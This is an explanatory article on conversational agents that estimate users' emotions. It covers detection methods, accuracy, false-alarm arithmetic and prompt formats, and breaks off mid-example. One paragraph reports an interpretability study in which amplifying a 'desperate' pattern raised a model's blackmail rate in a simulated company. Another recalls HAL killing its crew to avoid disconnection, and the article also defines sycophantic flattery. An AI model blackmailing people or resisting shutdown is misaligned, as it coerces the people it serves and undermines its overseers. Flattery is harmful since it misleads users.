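# Conversational agents that respond to the user's emotion: how they work and how to design them well

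## What an emotion-responsive agent is and how it works in outline

An emotion-responsive conversational agent is a computer program that talks with people in text or speech, estimates the emotion a user expresses, and bases its reply on both the user's words and that estimate. It can estimate emotion from the user's wording, voice or face. Researchers in human-computer interaction (HCI), the study of how people use computers and how to design computers for them, have built such agents since the late 1990s.

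Suppose a web form loses a user's answers and the agent asks for them again. The user says "Fine, I'll do it again" in a flat voice. A text-only agent receives an accurate transcript, in which the user seems to agree, so it answers something like "Great! Let's start with your date of birth." An emotion-responsive agent receives the same transcript plus an estimate that the voice sounded low in energy and mildly displeased. It might reply that the form was at fault, that the first page is safe, and that only two questions remain. The estimate comes from prosody (the pitch, rhythm, loudness and timbre of speech), which a transcript leaves out.

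In *Reading the Mood Behind Words*, Jeong, Na and colleagues (2026) built two virtual-reality agents much like these. Both ran on the same language model, a neural network that has learned from a very large body of text to predict what comes next and writes replies by making such predictions repeatedly. One agent received only the transcript. The other also received a tag before the transcript, such as "[Angry]", which a separate program had derived from the sound of the voice. Its system prompt (the standing instructions a language model receives before the user's message) included a worked example. If "I ate lunch today" is tagged happy, the agent should ask cheerfully about the meal; if it is tagged sad, the agent should remark that the user sounds a bit down and ask whether something went wrong.

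Thirty undergraduates spoke twelve scripted sentences to each agent, acting happy, sad or angry. Nine of the sentences had neutral wording, such as a forecast of heavy rain. Twenty-eight of the students preferred the agent with the emotion tags. However, the system prompts also differed. The agent with the tags was told to respond to the tagged emotion, while the other was told to show empathy only when the words themselves carried emotion. The students were therefore mostly comparing an agent that acknowledged a feeling with one that did not, and Jeong and colleagues concede that a better comparison agent would have guessed the emotion from the text.

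The students were also acting, so their expressed emotion, which others could hear or see, may have differed from their felt emotion, which is what they experienced themselves. Rosalind Picard wrote in *Affective Computing*, a 1995 technical report from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), that nobody can observe another person's emotional state directly, only the signs that the person gives off, willingly or not. An agent can't observe it directly either, so it produces an emotion readout, which is an estimate of what the user is expressing. The readout can be a label, a set of probabilities or a pair of coordinates. The coordinates usually measure valence (how pleasant or unpleasant the emotion is) and arousal (how activated or calm it is). The flat "Fine" would be a little below neutral on valence and low on arousal, while the same word shouted would be high on arousal.

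### The loop

A turn of conversation takes the agent through six steps, and the last of them feeds the next turn.

1. Sense. A microphone, a camera or the typed text supplies signs of emotion, and a recogniser, a program that has learned from examples, scores them. It can miss what a human listener would catch. The recogniser in the virtual-reality study picked up 92.2% of the acted happiness and 95.4% of the acted sadness but only 19.3% of the acted anger, probably, according to Jeong and colleagues, because it had learned from English speech and the students spoke Korean. Even the good figures flatter it. The program knew in advance which emotion the student was supposed to act, and only checked whether the probability of that emotion passed 25%. It could overlook anger, but it had no chance to mistake anger for sadness.

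2. Represent. The scores become a readout. In a system by Stacchio, Ubaldi and colleagues (2025), in *Empathic Prompting*, commercial software reads the user's face, and an intermediate program averages the readings over time, throws out missing or contradictory ones and turns the rest into descriptive words. The trouble is that the available words may not fit. Picard (2003), in *Affective computing*, an article answering critics of the field, borrows a comparison with the weather: people have names for blizzards and hurricanes but few for the ordinary states in between. The flat "Fine" is one of those states.

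3. Combine. The readout joins the message, and one of the two can drown out the other. Yang, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *ParaS2S*, tested voice systems on sentences that call for different replies in different tones, for instance a compliment spoken sincerely or sarcastically, and found that most of the systems inferred the speaker's state from the words alone.

4. Choose. The agent can acknowledge the emotion, repair its cause, soften its tone, ask a question, or leave the matter alone, and it can pick wrongly. The classic case is Microsoft's animated paperclip, an office assistant that, in Picard's description, put on joyful expressions right after annoying people. Often the right choice is to do nothing. Yang and colleagues kept questions such as who is president of the United States out of their test, because no tone of voice should change the answer.

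5. Reply. The agent delivers its words, with a synthetic voice or face if it has one, and good words can still arrive late, run too long or come in the wrong voice. The agents in virtual reality took about three seconds to respond. In a pilot with five people, Stacchio and colleagues saw wordy replies and some suggestions that did not suit the user.

6. Observe. The user's next words, tone or silence are evidence about whether the reply worked, and a system that misreads them will adapt in the wrong direction. In *Toward Computers That Recognize and Respond to User Emotion* (2000), Picard warned that few systems of the time could adapt themselves without simply making the user's frustration escalate.

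An error at one step of this chain affects the steps after it. A tag such as "[Angry]" does not show how confident the recogniser was, and the system prompt in the virtual-reality study called the tags critical signals that the agent must never ignore. A false tag would therefore have directly affected the reply. The observation step could catch such a mistake, but the study did not test it because each trial ended after one reply.

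### Detecting, responding, displaying and having

Discussions of emotional machines often confuse detecting, responding to, displaying and having an emotion. Detecting an emotion means estimating it from outward signs, which a program can do without responding to the user. For example, Picard's 2000 paper describes how a computer could record which part of an interface a person was using when most frustrated, and send the record to a designer. Responding means that the estimate changes what the system does next, as when a tutoring program moves to an easier exercise without comment. Displaying an emotion means producing signs of it, such as a smile or a sorry tone of voice. For years the Macintosh displayed a smiling face whenever it started up successfully, whatever the user's mood. Having an emotion means being in that emotional state oneself.

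A machine can detect, respond to and display emotion without having it. A recogniser computes the probability of an emotion, the system adds a tag to the prompt, and a language model writes a sentence of concern. None of these steps requires the machine to feel anything. People find it hard to separate these abilities from having emotion because someone who notices a friend's distress and looks sad about it usually is sad.

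Picard's 1995 report already made many of these distinctions. It sorted computers into four categories by whether they could perceive emotion and whether they could express it, and it deliberately left out a further category for computers that act on emotions of their own. Its example of such a computer was HAL, the spaceship computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which becomes afraid of disconnection and kills most of the crew. Her book of the same name, *Affective Computing* (Picard, 1997), went further and proposed that some computers should "have" emotions, though it put the verb in quotation marks and promised to explain why. By 2003 she was reminding readers that she had always doubted that machines might have feelings.

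In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) looked for emotion inside Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by their employer, the AI company Anthropic. According to Anthropic, they had the model write short stories about characters experiencing each of 171 emotions, fed the stories back in, and identified a pattern of internal activity for each emotion. These patterns affect behaviour. When the researchers strengthened the "desperate" pattern and suppressed the "calm" one, the model's rate of blackmail in a simulated company rose from 22% to 72%. They call such patterns "functional emotions" but do not claim that the model feels anything.

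The psychologists Goldenberg and Gross (2026) argue in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* that even this goes too far, because an emotion does more than affect output. Fear, for example, narrows attention, speeds up decisions and prepares the body for action throughout an episode. They think the patterns in Claude shift its output in the same way as any other feature of the context, so the model has only learned to represent emotion concepts. They do not rule out that a future model could meet their standard, which does not require a body or conscious feelings. The dispute matters for explaining why a model flatters or threatens people, but an agent can apologise for a lost form at the right moment whichever side is correct.

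### Where the idea came from

Picard came to the subject reluctantly. She was an electrical engineer at the MIT Media Laboratory, working on computer vision and awaiting a tenure decision. In *Affective Computing* (Picard, 2010), a memoir of the field's beginnings, she recalls that she first looked for someone else, "ideally male and established", to take it on. Neuroscience persuaded her to pursue it herself. Studies of patients with frontal lobe damage suggested that people who cannot feel emotion normally also make bad decisions, and other work linked emotion to attention and perception, which were recurring problems in her vision systems. A journal rejected her manifesto, and one reviewer thought it better suited to an in-flight magazine. She still renamed her research group "Affective Computing" in August 1995.

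The 1995 report defined affective computing as computing that "relates to, arises from, or influences emotions"; the 1997 book added "deliberately" before "influences". One of its scenarios is a computer piano teacher that goes through most of the loop. If the pupil plays well and seems pleased, the teacher offers harder exercises. If it detects frustration along with many wrong notes, it slows down and encourages the pupil. Distress without wrong notes is ambiguous because the piece may be a moving requiem or a key may have stuck, so the teacher may need to ask. Because the same expression leads to different treatment depending on the context, the agent combines the readout with the message before choosing a reply.

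The report also sketched some mathematics for the readout, a hidden Markov model. The person is in one of several emotional states, say interest, joy or distress, which the computer cannot observe. Each state has some probability of leading to each of the others, and some probability of producing a given sign, such as a particular inflection of the voice. Write s₁, s₂, s₃ for the successive states and v₁, v₂, v₃ for the signs that the computer records. The computer then looks for the sequence of states that makes this product largest:

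P(s₁) · P(v₁ | s₁) · P(s₂ | s₁) · P(v₂ | s₂) · P(s₃ | s₂) · P(v₃ | s₃)

A single odd inflection therefore has little effect on the result if the states before and after it make it improbable. Picard wanted to fit such a model to one person at a time, which avoids having to settle whether everyone shows anger in the same way.

In *Affective Computing for HCI*, Picard (1999) proposed that computers adapt to a user's emotion only in situations where knowing that the user is confused or annoyed would improve the interaction. She wrote that some computers are useful as "rigid tools" and can stay that way, and she did not want the opposite extreme of machines that "twitch at every emotional expression". For example, information about the user's emotion is useful to an agent that has just lost the user's form, but not to a pocket calculator.

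### What language models changed

Conversational agents are older than affective computing. ELIZA, from 1966, matched patterns in what the user typed, whereas *Interactive Communication* (2025) points out that language models take account of context and generate an individual response. This difference matters greatly for emotion-responsive agents. Early ones, including the agent Klein, Moon and Picard used in 1999 to try to calm frustrated game players, relied on a strategy and phrases that their designers had prepared. These agents could use a readout of the user's emotion to choose among the prepared replies, but they had no reply for situations their designers had not written for.

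A language model takes the readout as words. Each piece of text it writes depends on everything in its input, so putting the word "sad" in front of a message can alter the reply's vocabulary, length, order of points and advice, and whether it ends in a question. Conditioning means giving a model extra information so that its output depends on that information. Stacchio and colleagues condition their model entirely through the prompt, without changing the model itself. A designer can therefore swap the face reader for a voice recogniser, or one language model for another, and a supervisor can read exactly how the user was described to the model. The alternative is fine-tuning, which trains an existing model further on examples of the desired behaviour. Fine-tuning changes the model's internal parameters, so it affects every conversation, with or without a readout.

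A designer could check every sentence in a script, but nobody can read in advance everything a language model might write to a sad user. The readout can affect both how a reply sounds and what it presents as true. Warmth is the degree to which a system's replies lead users to infer friendliness and good intent. Sycophancy is agreeing with or flattering the user instead of being truthful or giving good advice. Suppose the deadline passed yesterday, and the user with the lost form asks in the same flat voice whether the application will still count. A warm reply would break the news gently and explain how to request an extension, while a sycophantic one would say that the application will probably be fine.

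## How a system reads emotion, and how often it is wrong

An agent can read emotion from the user's words, voice, face or bodily signals, or it can ask the user. These channels can disagree, as when the user with the lost form sounded less agreeable than their words. The result therefore depends on which channels the system uses and how much weight it gives each.

### Words, voice, face, body and self-report

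A text detector takes in the typed message or a transcript of speech, preferably with the earlier turns. The simplest programs count words from a list that rates each one as pleasant or unpleasant. Others start from a language model such as RoBERTa, which converts a sentence into a long row of numbers, and learn from labelled examples how those numbers relate to emotions. A designer can also ask a general-purpose language model to name the emotion in the conversation so far. All of these methods have trouble with irony and politeness. "Great, just what I needed" sounds positive even when it is a complaint, and a polite customer may write "no problem" when there is a serious one. Text detectors also confuse the topic with the user's mood. Dragut, Lacuesta and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating multimodal emotion recognition in proactive conversational agents*, used GPT-4 to classify the emotions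 of people chatting with a robot. When someone told an old story containing a word like "scared", the model tended to classify the person as feeling bad now, even if they finished the story at ease.

Voice detectors analyse the sound of speech, usually a few seconds at a time. Older ones measured pitch, loudness and speaking rate, while most current ones build on a network such as WavLM or HuBERT, which has learned general patterns of speech from unlabelled recordings. A newer option is the speech language model, which takes a recording plus written instructions and produces a text answer. The wording of the instructions strongly affects the results. *VoxEmo* (Zhang, Chou and colleagues, 2026) tested two such models on 35 collections of emotional speech in 15 languages. For one of them, Qwen2-Audio, scores with the best and worst of five prompts differed by more than 20 points out of 100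 on 11 of the collections.

Background noise, an unfamiliar accent or language, and acted training data can all mislead a voice detector. In scripted collections, actors speak the same sentences in every emotion, so the words carry no information about the emotion, whereas angry people outside the studio tend to say angry things. Zhang and colleagues found that telling Qwen2-Audio to transcribe the words before judging the emotion lowered its score on 22 of the 28 acted collections but raised it on six of the seven that came from podcasts, television, talk shows and online media. The other model, Audio Flamingo 3, did not improve on any of those seven. A designer who chose a prompt by testing it on acted speech could easily choose the wrong one for real users.

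Software that reads emotion from faces either goes straight from the image to an emotion or first estimates which facial muscles have moved. The second method usually relies on the Facial Action Coding System, a numbered list of visible movements in which 4 is a lowered brow and 12 is a raised lip corner. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) reports that automatic coding agrees with expert coders more than 90% of the time on posed, well-lit pictures taken from the front. In a 2017 competition with less controlled images, accuracy fell below 83%. Poor lighting, a turned head or a hand over the mouth can all reduce accuracy. These figures measure only the detection of muscle movements, and inferring emotion from those movements adds more errors.

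Wearable sensors can supply heart rate, breathing and skin conductance, which rises with sweat, but these signals do not identify emotions. Barrett and colleagues cite statistical summaries of hundreds of experiments that found no reliable bodily pattern for any emotion category. Skin conductance rises in some angry people but falls or stays the same in others. It also rises with other emotions and when someone climbs stairs. At best, an agent may learn from these signals that something about the user has changed.

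The most direct way to learn what a user feels is to ask. The user can answer with a sentence, a rating or, like Dragut's participants, a point on a grid of valence and arousal. But Barrett and colleagues note that people can have an emotion without being aware of it, and that some people, those with alexithymia, have great difficulty putting emotions into words. Others will say they are fine out of politeness. Frequent questions also interrupt the task, so an agent can't ask at every turn.

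### One label, several probabilities or two coordinates

Zhang and colleagues explain why they record listeners' votes as probabilities with the example of a clip that one person hears as neutral, two as angry and two as sad. A detector that outputs a single label has to pick anger or sadness. If it outputs "sad", the agent receives no indication that anger was equally likely. A single label also doesn't distinguish mild annoyance from fury.

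Giving each label a probability (here 0.2 for neutral, 0.4 for anger, 0.4 for sadness and 0 for happiness) preserves the listeners' disagreement. It doesn't show whether the speaker sounded both angry and sad or whether listeners heard one ambiguous sound in different ways. The probabilities must also add up to one across a fixed list of labels, so if the list omits concentration, the system has to assign other labels to a user who is concentrating.

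Valence and arousal coordinates need no list of emotions and express degree, but they don't identify the kind of emotion. Anger and fear are both unpleasant and activated, though an angry user may want the fault fixed and a frightened one may want reassurance. Some systems add a third scale, dominance, which runs from weak to strong and helps separate the two. Averaging listeners' ratings loses more information. Suppose the two people who heard anger rated arousal at 6 on a seven-point scale, the two who heard sadness rated it at 2, and the fifth rated it at 4. The mean is 4, the same as if all five had chosen 4.

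Keeping listeners' disagreement in the training data also makes detectors better. *MEDUSA* (Chatzichristodoulou, Kosmopoulou and colleagues, 2025) trained its voice detectors on all the listeners' votes for each clip. Replacing the votes with a single winning label lowered the detectors' scores by about 8% on average.

### Detectors learn what listeners hear

All of these votes come from listeners, which limits what a detector can learn. Much recent voice research uses MSP-Podcast, a large collection of English podcast clips. *Developing a High-performance Framework for Speech Emotion Recognition in Naturalistic Conditions Challenge* (2025) reports that at least five crowd workers judged each clip. According to *Speech Emotion Recognition with ASR Integration* (2026), a majority vote settled the emotion category, and the average of the ratings gave valence, arousal and dominance. The speakers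 took no part in the labelling. Acted collections usually take their labels from the emotion the actor intended to portray, which is not a felt emotion either.

A detector with a perfect score on podcasts would therefore always match what most listeners heard, but it could still be wrong about every speaker who was hiding distress behind a joke. Hume AI's *Empathic Voice Interface FAQ* cautions developers that its labels do not imply felt emotion. How much this matters depends on what the detector is used for. If an agent only needs to respond as a considerate stranger would, what a stranger would hear is a sensible target. But a service that uses the same detector to find users in trouble needs to know what they feel, and the training data contain no direct evidence of that.

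### The dispute over expression and feeling

The gap would matter less if expressions revealed feelings dependably. Psychologists have argued for decades about whether they do, focusing mostly on faces. In a 2019 review, Lisa Feldman Barrett and four co-authors examined what they call the common view, that anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise each have a distinctive facial configuration from which an observer can infer the emotion. For an observer to infer anger from a scowl, people must scowl most of the time when they are angry (reliability) and seldom when they are not (specificity).

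The review found weak evidence for reliability. It draws on a meta-analysis of 76 studies with 4,487 participants, in which the expected facial configuration appeared in 22% of emotional episodes on average, ranging from 11% to 35% depending on the emotion. The correlation between the intensity of the expression and the measured emotion was 0.31. People scowl in anger more often than chance would predict, but a system that relied on scowls to detect anger would miss most of it. Evidence on specificity is thinner, because most studies don't report how often a face appears without its emotion. But people also scowl when they concentrate, and they can produce at will the eye-wrinkling smile that was supposed to mark genuine happiness.

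The main defenders of inferring emotion from expressions hold the basic-emotion view, and they concede that expressions vary. Barrett and colleagues quote two of them, Keltner and Cordaro, as writing in 2017 that no "one-to-one correspondence" exists between particular muscle actions or vocal cues and every experience of an emotion. Defenders of the view explain the variation by proposing that each emotion has a core pattern, which people modify when they suppress their feelings or follow local rules about what to show. On this account, an angry person who smiles at a customer has masked a scowl. Barrett and colleagues report a rival explanation, in which the smile is simply how that person expresses anger at work.

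Newer research that supports inferring emotion from expressions uses much more data and finer distinctions than six categories. *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* (2024) applied neural networks to 45,231 videos of people's reactions in North America, Europe and Japan, and identified 12 dimensions of facial expression that differentiate emotional experiences. This is good evidence that faces carry information about feelings, but it does not show that a detector can tell what one person is feeling from their face at one moment, which is what an agent always has to do. Similarly, men are taller than women on average, but height is a poor way to guess a stranger's sex.

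Other evidence supports the sceptics, especially on the importance of context. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* (Le Mau, Hoemann and colleagues, 2021) examined 604 photographs of actors given detailed scenarios, such as a biker leaving a bar just as a Porsche backs into his Harley. Of 13 emotions, only fear, happiness and surprise had even moderately reliable and specific facial expressions. Viewers also judged a face differently when they could read the scenario. Barrett co-wrote the paper, and still photographs leave out movement, which may help in reading emotion.

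*Emotion Perception in Hadza Hunter-Gatherers* reports two studies in northern Tanzania that found little evidence of universal emotion perception from faces, and it attributes the results to cultural learning. One set of labelled faces may therefore not suit every country an agent serves.

A designer can most defensibly treat expressions as weak evidence of feeling that becomes stronger when the system also knows the situation. If the system knows that the user's form was lost, that is a better reason to think the user is annoyed than anything in their face.

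### Accuracy on spontaneous speech

*The Interspeech 2025 Challenge on Speech Emotion Recognition in Naturalistic Conditions* (Naini, Goncalves and colleagues, 2025) describes the best recent test of voice detectors, a competition that used spontaneous speech from MSP-Podcast. The organisers counted 93 research teams. The main task was to assign each clip to one of eight classes: anger, happiness, sadness, fear, surprise, contempt, disgust or neutral. The winners, Chatzichristodoulou and colleagues, combined 14 models, most of which used both the sound and a transcript. Their accuracy was 43.2%, compared with 12.5% for guessing evenly among the classes.

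So the winning system did far better than guessing but still disagreed with the listeners' verdict on more than half of the clips. The organisers had removed clips on which the listeners could not agree, which made the test easier than real life. But the test also required distinctions that few agents need, such as telling contempt from disgust, so a detector that only has to separate upset users from the rest should do better than 43%.

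Zhang and colleagues' results are similar, although they come from a different kind of system. They report macro-F1, a score that requires some explanation. For each emotion, precision P is the share of the detector's calls that are right, and recall R is the share of true cases that it catches. The two combine as

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

and macro-F1 is the average over all emotions, so that rare ones count as much as common ones. After fine-tuning on each collection, Qwen2-Audio averaged 66.0 out of 100 on acted speech and 40.1 on speech from podcasts, television and similar sources. Those seven collections have between four and 14 emotion classes, so no single chance level applies. The drop of 26 points is the figure to remember when a product cites its accuracy without naming the data. Both of the models tested are small by current standards, at about 7 billion parameters, and larger ones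 may well do better. They will still face listeners who disagree with one another.

### Differences between groups of users

Average accuracy can hide large differences between users, most clearly between speakers of different languages. *ERM-MinMaxGAP* (2026) compared speech language models across languages and found that emotion was generally easiest to recognise in English and hardest in Japanese. The recogniser in the virtual-reality study fits this pattern, as it missed most of the Korean students' acted anger.

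Emotion detectors can score differently on men and women, but which sex they score higher on varies. *CO-VADA* (2025) cites earlier work in which detectors scored higher on female speakers. *Is It Still Fair?* (2025) compares several methods across speech datasets. One method scored about 58 on men's anger and 70 on women's, while another scored 64 on men's and 48 on women's. A designer therefore can't correct for sex with a fixed adjustment and has to measure the gap in the system actually in use. Adding text to the audio doesn't reliably close the gap. In *ERM-MinMaxGAP*, it often improved accuracy, but the gap widened in some of the models that became more accurate.

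Older people are largely missing from the data. *How to Explore Biases in Speech Emotion AI with Users?* (2025) cites a count in which only five of 92 datasets included anyone aged 65 or over. *CO-VADA* notes that speech recognition also makes more errors on children's and elderly voices, and does much worse for people with speech disorders such as dysarthria. Because many voice agents read emotion partly from a transcript, these errors may also cause them to misread the user's emotion.

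### Readouts against self-reports in live conversation

Most of these figures measure agreement with listeners or actors. The 2026 study by Dragut and colleagues instead compared readouts with what users said they had felt. Twenty people aged 22 to 90 each had two unscripted conversations, each about five minutes long, with a humanoid robot that chose what to ask. One program classified the user's facial expression as one of six emotions, while GPT-4 analysed the dialogue every three turns.

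The face reader had no label for some feelings, such as calmness. In the 21 cases where it had a label for the feeling the user reported, it matched the self-report five times (23.8%). Guessing would have produced three or four matches (16.7%), so the study gives almost no reason to think that the face reader worked at all. It detected disgust or anger in 25 of the 40 conversations, while users mostly reported happiness, calmness or attention. Dragut and colleagues attribute this to a "poker face", meaning that people talking to a machine look serious because they are concentrating. They add that the laboratory setting probably made the effect stronger.

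GPT-4 did better, with 45% agreement over a wider range of emotions. It recognised 12 of the 14 cases of happiness but only two of the nine cases of calmness and one of the eight cases of attention. However, a program that answered "happiness" every time would have scored 35%, and in the second conversation the robot was trying to make every user happy, which gave the model a cheerful dialogue to analyse. A laboratory study of twenty people can't establish how accurate such systems are in general, though it does support the paper's advice to trust words over faces and to ask the user when the two conflict.

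Users still rated the robot's understanding of their emotions 3.6 out of 5 after the first conversation and 4.0 after the second. A team that judged its detector by asking users whether they felt understood would have concluded that it worked.

### Why most alarms can be false

Even a much better detector can be wrong most of the times it raises an alarm, if what it looks for is rare. Take an illustrative case with invented numbers. Distressed users send 5% of the messages that an agent receives. A detector catches 80% of those messages and wrongly flags 10% of the rest. Out of 1,000 messages, 50 come from distressed users, and the detector flags 40 of them. It also flags 95 of the other 950. That makes 135 alarms, of which 40 are right:

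P(distressed | alarm) = (0.05 × 0.80) / (0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.10) ≈ 0.30

About 70% of the alarms are false, even though the detector wrongly flags only 10% of the users who are not distressed. For half of the alarms to be right, that false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 4%. On a support line where half of the messages come from distressed users, 89% of the same detector's alarms would be right. Designers therefore can't judge how far to trust an alarm from a vendor's accuracy figure unless they also estimate how common distress is among their own users.

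If a second detector of the same quality read a different channel, and the two detectors' errors were independent, the 30% would rise to about 77% when both gave the alarm. The errors often won't be independent. For example, a user who retells a sad film with feeling may set off false alarms in both the text and voice detectors. An answer from the user is usually better evidence than another sensor.

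How far an agent acts on a readout should depend on how much harm a mistake would do. When only 30% of flagged users are distressed, the agent can reasonably slow down, use plainer language or ask an open question, because these do little harm to the rest. The alarm alone does not justify telling users they are upset, dropping the task they came for, or alerting someone else. The detector in the example also misses 10 of the 50 distressed messages, so if a user writes "I can't cope with this" and the readout is calm, the agent should go by the words.

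## Combining the emotion readout with the user's message

The agent has to combine the recogniser's readout with what the user said, and the readout's format matters a lot. Current designs differ in how much of the recogniser's uncertainty they pass on, and in whether the recogniser or the language model interprets the user's emotion.

### A label before the transcript

The virtual-reality agent that Jeong and colleagues built uses the simplest format, one word in square brackets and then the transcript:

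`[Angry] It is supposed to rain heavily tomorrow.`

Whisper, a speech recogniser from OpenAI, transcribed each recording, and an emotion recogniser based on HuBERT labelled its emotion. The language model GPT-4.1 then wrote a reply for the avatar to speak. Running these programs one after another caused the delay of about three seconds, which Jeong and colleagues think may have disturbed the rhythm of turn-taking.

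The students rated the agent with labels higher than the text-only agent for rapport (4.80 against 3.81 on a seven-point scale) and for the quality of the dialogue (5.44 against 4.63). They also felt better after talking to it (7.70 against 5.80 on a nine-point scale of pleasantness). Although 28 of the 30 students preferred it overall, the group rated the text-only agent slightly higher for attractiveness (3.73 against 3.48) and for interest and enjoyment (5.89 against 5.66).

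Jeong and colleagues interpret the mixed result as a trade-off between an easy, novel chat and a more useful one, but they may be reading too much into it. They compared the agents on twenty measures, and at the 5% significance level about one measure in twenty will differ by chance alone. The gaps in rapport and dialogue quality are too large to be due to chance, but the two gaps that favoured the text-only agent could be.

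It is harder to tell how much of the preference came from the label itself, because the study had no comparison agent that guessed the emotion from the words. The recogniser detected only 19.3% of the acted anger and labelled the rest neutral. Each student spoke four angry lines to the agent, so on average about three of them reached GPT-4.1 labelled neutral. The students still preferred this agent, presumably because it responded to their happiness and sadness.

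The HuBERT model computed a probability for each of four states (happy, sad, angry and neutral), but GPT-4.1 received only a one-word label. Jeong and colleagues suggest passing on the confidence as well.

### Ranked expressions after the message

Hume AI's Empathic Voice Interface, or EVI, passed on more. It was a commercial service for building voice agents, and in a notice on Hume's *Speech-to-Speech (EVI)* page the company set the end of access for 13 November 2026. Its input format is still one of the best documented. A message could reach the language model like this:

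`I can't sleep before the interview. {very anxious, quite sad, quite distressed}`

One model transcribed the speech while another scored the voice for 48 expressions. The software turned the three highest scores into words and put them in braces after the transcript. A language model chosen by the developer wrote the reply, and Hume AI's own speech model spoke it, adjusting its tone to the text, the earlier turns and the user's voice. Hume told developers that the scores were more stable for whole sentences than for single words.

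Three expressions can show a mixture that one label can't, such as anxiety with some sadness. But the adverbs are easy to misread as the strength of an emotion. Hume defined each score as its model's confidence that listeners would hear a given expression. In the ordinary English that language models learn from, "very anxious" means strong anxiety. The sample instructions in Hume's *Prompt Engineering for EVI* reinforce this misreading, because they tell the language model to acknowledge rage when the tag is "extremely angry". A user who sounded clearly but mildly irritated could therefore get a reply meant for someone furious.

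The same guide is also inconsistent about whether the agent should name the user's emotions. Its sample instructions tell the model not to repeat the expressions or mention them directly, but in its worked example the agent tells an anxious user that they seem to be feeling some anxiety. Hume calls examples one of the most effective ways to shape replies, so a developer who copied both the instructions and the example would probably have got an agent that named the user's emotions.

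Developers could attach actions to the readout. Hume suggested having the agent alert another system when a user was very frustrated, or explain a concept in more depth when the user sounded doubtful. These actions depended on written instructions. Hume added its own guidance on expressions to the developer's prompt. If the developer switched that guidance off, the language model still received the readout in braces, but without an explanation of what it meant.

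### Facial readings in the system prompt

A face keeps changing while its owner types, so a system that reads faces has to decide which moment counts. In Empathic Prompting, Stacchio and colleagues take one reading per second, consisting of the strongest emotion plus its intensity, valence and arousal. When the user sends a message, the server looks at the last three seconds and keeps the emotion with the most votes. It averages valence and arousal over only the readings that voted for the winner. The prompt then contains a line like this one, followed by the user's text:

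`Input (Emotion Status): (Sadness, Intensity=0.6, Valence=-0.4, Arousal=0.3)`

The vote removes flicker, but at one reading per second it counts only about three readings. If two are sadness and one is anger, the prompt includes only the sadness. The window also covers the end of typing, when the user may be checking for spelling mistakes, and usually misses the moment when they read the agent's last reply.

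Stacchio and colleagues instruct the model to respond to the text first and then adjust its style to the numbers. They ask for energetic language when valence is above 0.6, a reassuring tone when it is below −0.6, and a balanced tone when it is between −0.2 and 0.2. They also ask for shorter sentences when arousal is above 0.6 and a slower pace when it is below 0.3. These ranges leave gaps, so no rule covers the sadness reading above (valence −0.4, arousal 0.3), which comes from the paper's own example.

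The tests were small, and they revealed several failures. To choose a language model, the team ran four candidates through 21 rounds of invented conversation and had another language model score them. The winner, DeepSeek-R1, scored 0.94 out of 1 for empathy but only 0.66 for following the system prompt, a measure on which none of the four reached the team's pass mark of 0.8. DeepSeek-R1 also took an average of 23 seconds to reply, by which time a facial reading that covers three seconds is long out of date. The other models averaged less than seven seconds.

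Five people tried the finished prototype, all from the project team. They found it likeable and intelligent, but their ratings of whether it left them relaxed or anxious were low and varied. In one session that the team examined closely, the model's reply to a happy face (intensity 0.78) began cheerfully but became neutral. When the face was angry, the model treated the user as vulnerable and distressed. It also made unfounded remarks about physical activity and repeated itself. The pilot shows that the parts work together, but not whether the facial readings improved the conversation, because nobody tried a version without them.

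A designer could also skip the emotion recogniser and give the language model numerical measurements of the user's facial expression. Schmidmaier, Harrich and Mayer (2024), in *Increasing Large Language Models Context Awareness through Nonverbal Cues*, did this with a prototype called ELLMO. Its prompt lists 52 facial features, such as browDownLeft and eyeSquintRight, each with an intensity from 0 to 1. The model has to infer the expression from these values and work out what it might mean.

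In preliminary tests, ChatGPT could infer emotion from facial data to some extent, such as happiness from raised corners of the mouth. Its replies were similar when Schmidmaier and colleagues gave it an emotion word or valence and arousal instead, so the extra detail brought no obvious benefit. Using facial data directly also makes errors harder to measure, because the language model interprets the face as part of producing its reply, whereas a designer can test a separate recogniser on its own. ELLMO used a single snapshot, taken when the user sent the message, and the team had to instruct the model not to recite the facial data to the user.

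### Training a model to use valence and arousal

All of these designs rely on a general-purpose model to understand instructions about emotion. Dindar, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Sympatheia*, instead fine-tuned a speech model to respond to coordinates, which they put in the system prompt:

`User emotion (valence=-0.75, arousal=-0.65)`

Both scales run from −1 to 1, and the team assigned these coordinates to sadness. The model also receives the user's speech as a sequence of sound codes, 12.5 per second. It continues the sequence with codes for a spoken reply, which a decoder turns into audio. Sympatheia therefore gets information about emotion from both the voice and the coordinates.

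To train the model to use the second source, Dindar and colleagues generated about 18,000 pairs of queries and replies, using language models to write the text and a synthetic voice to speak it. In about 12,000 of them, the user sounds emotional and the reply suits the emotion. The other 6,000 come from 500 neutral queries, each paired with twelve replies, one for each of eleven emotions and one for a neutral user. In one query, the user asks for a comfortable way to meet new people. Nearly all the replies recommend a class, a club or a hobby group, but the one for a tired user says it is fine to pause, and the one for an excited user suggests striking up conversations in cafés.

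Training adjusts the model to minimise this quantity:

L = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁, x, z)

Here x is the user's speech, z is the pair of coordinates, and yₜ is the next sound code of the reply the model should learn to give. The sum is small when the model gives each correct code a high probability. For the 500 neutral queries, x is the same in all twelve examples while the replies differ, so only z can help the model predict which reply is coming. If every query had only one reply, the model could have ignored the coordinates and guessed the tone from the words.

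A model that always receives coordinates in training may fail without them. Dindar and colleagues therefore left them out at random in a third of the non-neutral samples, so the model also learned to work from speech alone. They trained only a small set of added parameters, which took about eight hours on four GPUs.

### How averaging can produce the wrong emotion

A recogniser usually outputs probabilities, and Sympatheia needs one point. Dindar and colleagues compute an expected coordinate, in which each emotion's fixed position counts in proportion to its probability:

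ẑ = p₁μ₁ + p₂μ₂ + … + p_Kμ_K

Here p_k is the probability of emotion k, and μ_k is its anchor, the pair of coordinates that represents it. Dindar and colleagues chose the anchors by judgment and do not present them as psychological facts. Sadness is at (−0.75, −0.65), frustration at (−0.80, 0.35) and neutral at (0, 0).

Suppose a recogniser reads the user with the lost form as 50% sad, 30% frustrated and 20% neutral. Then:

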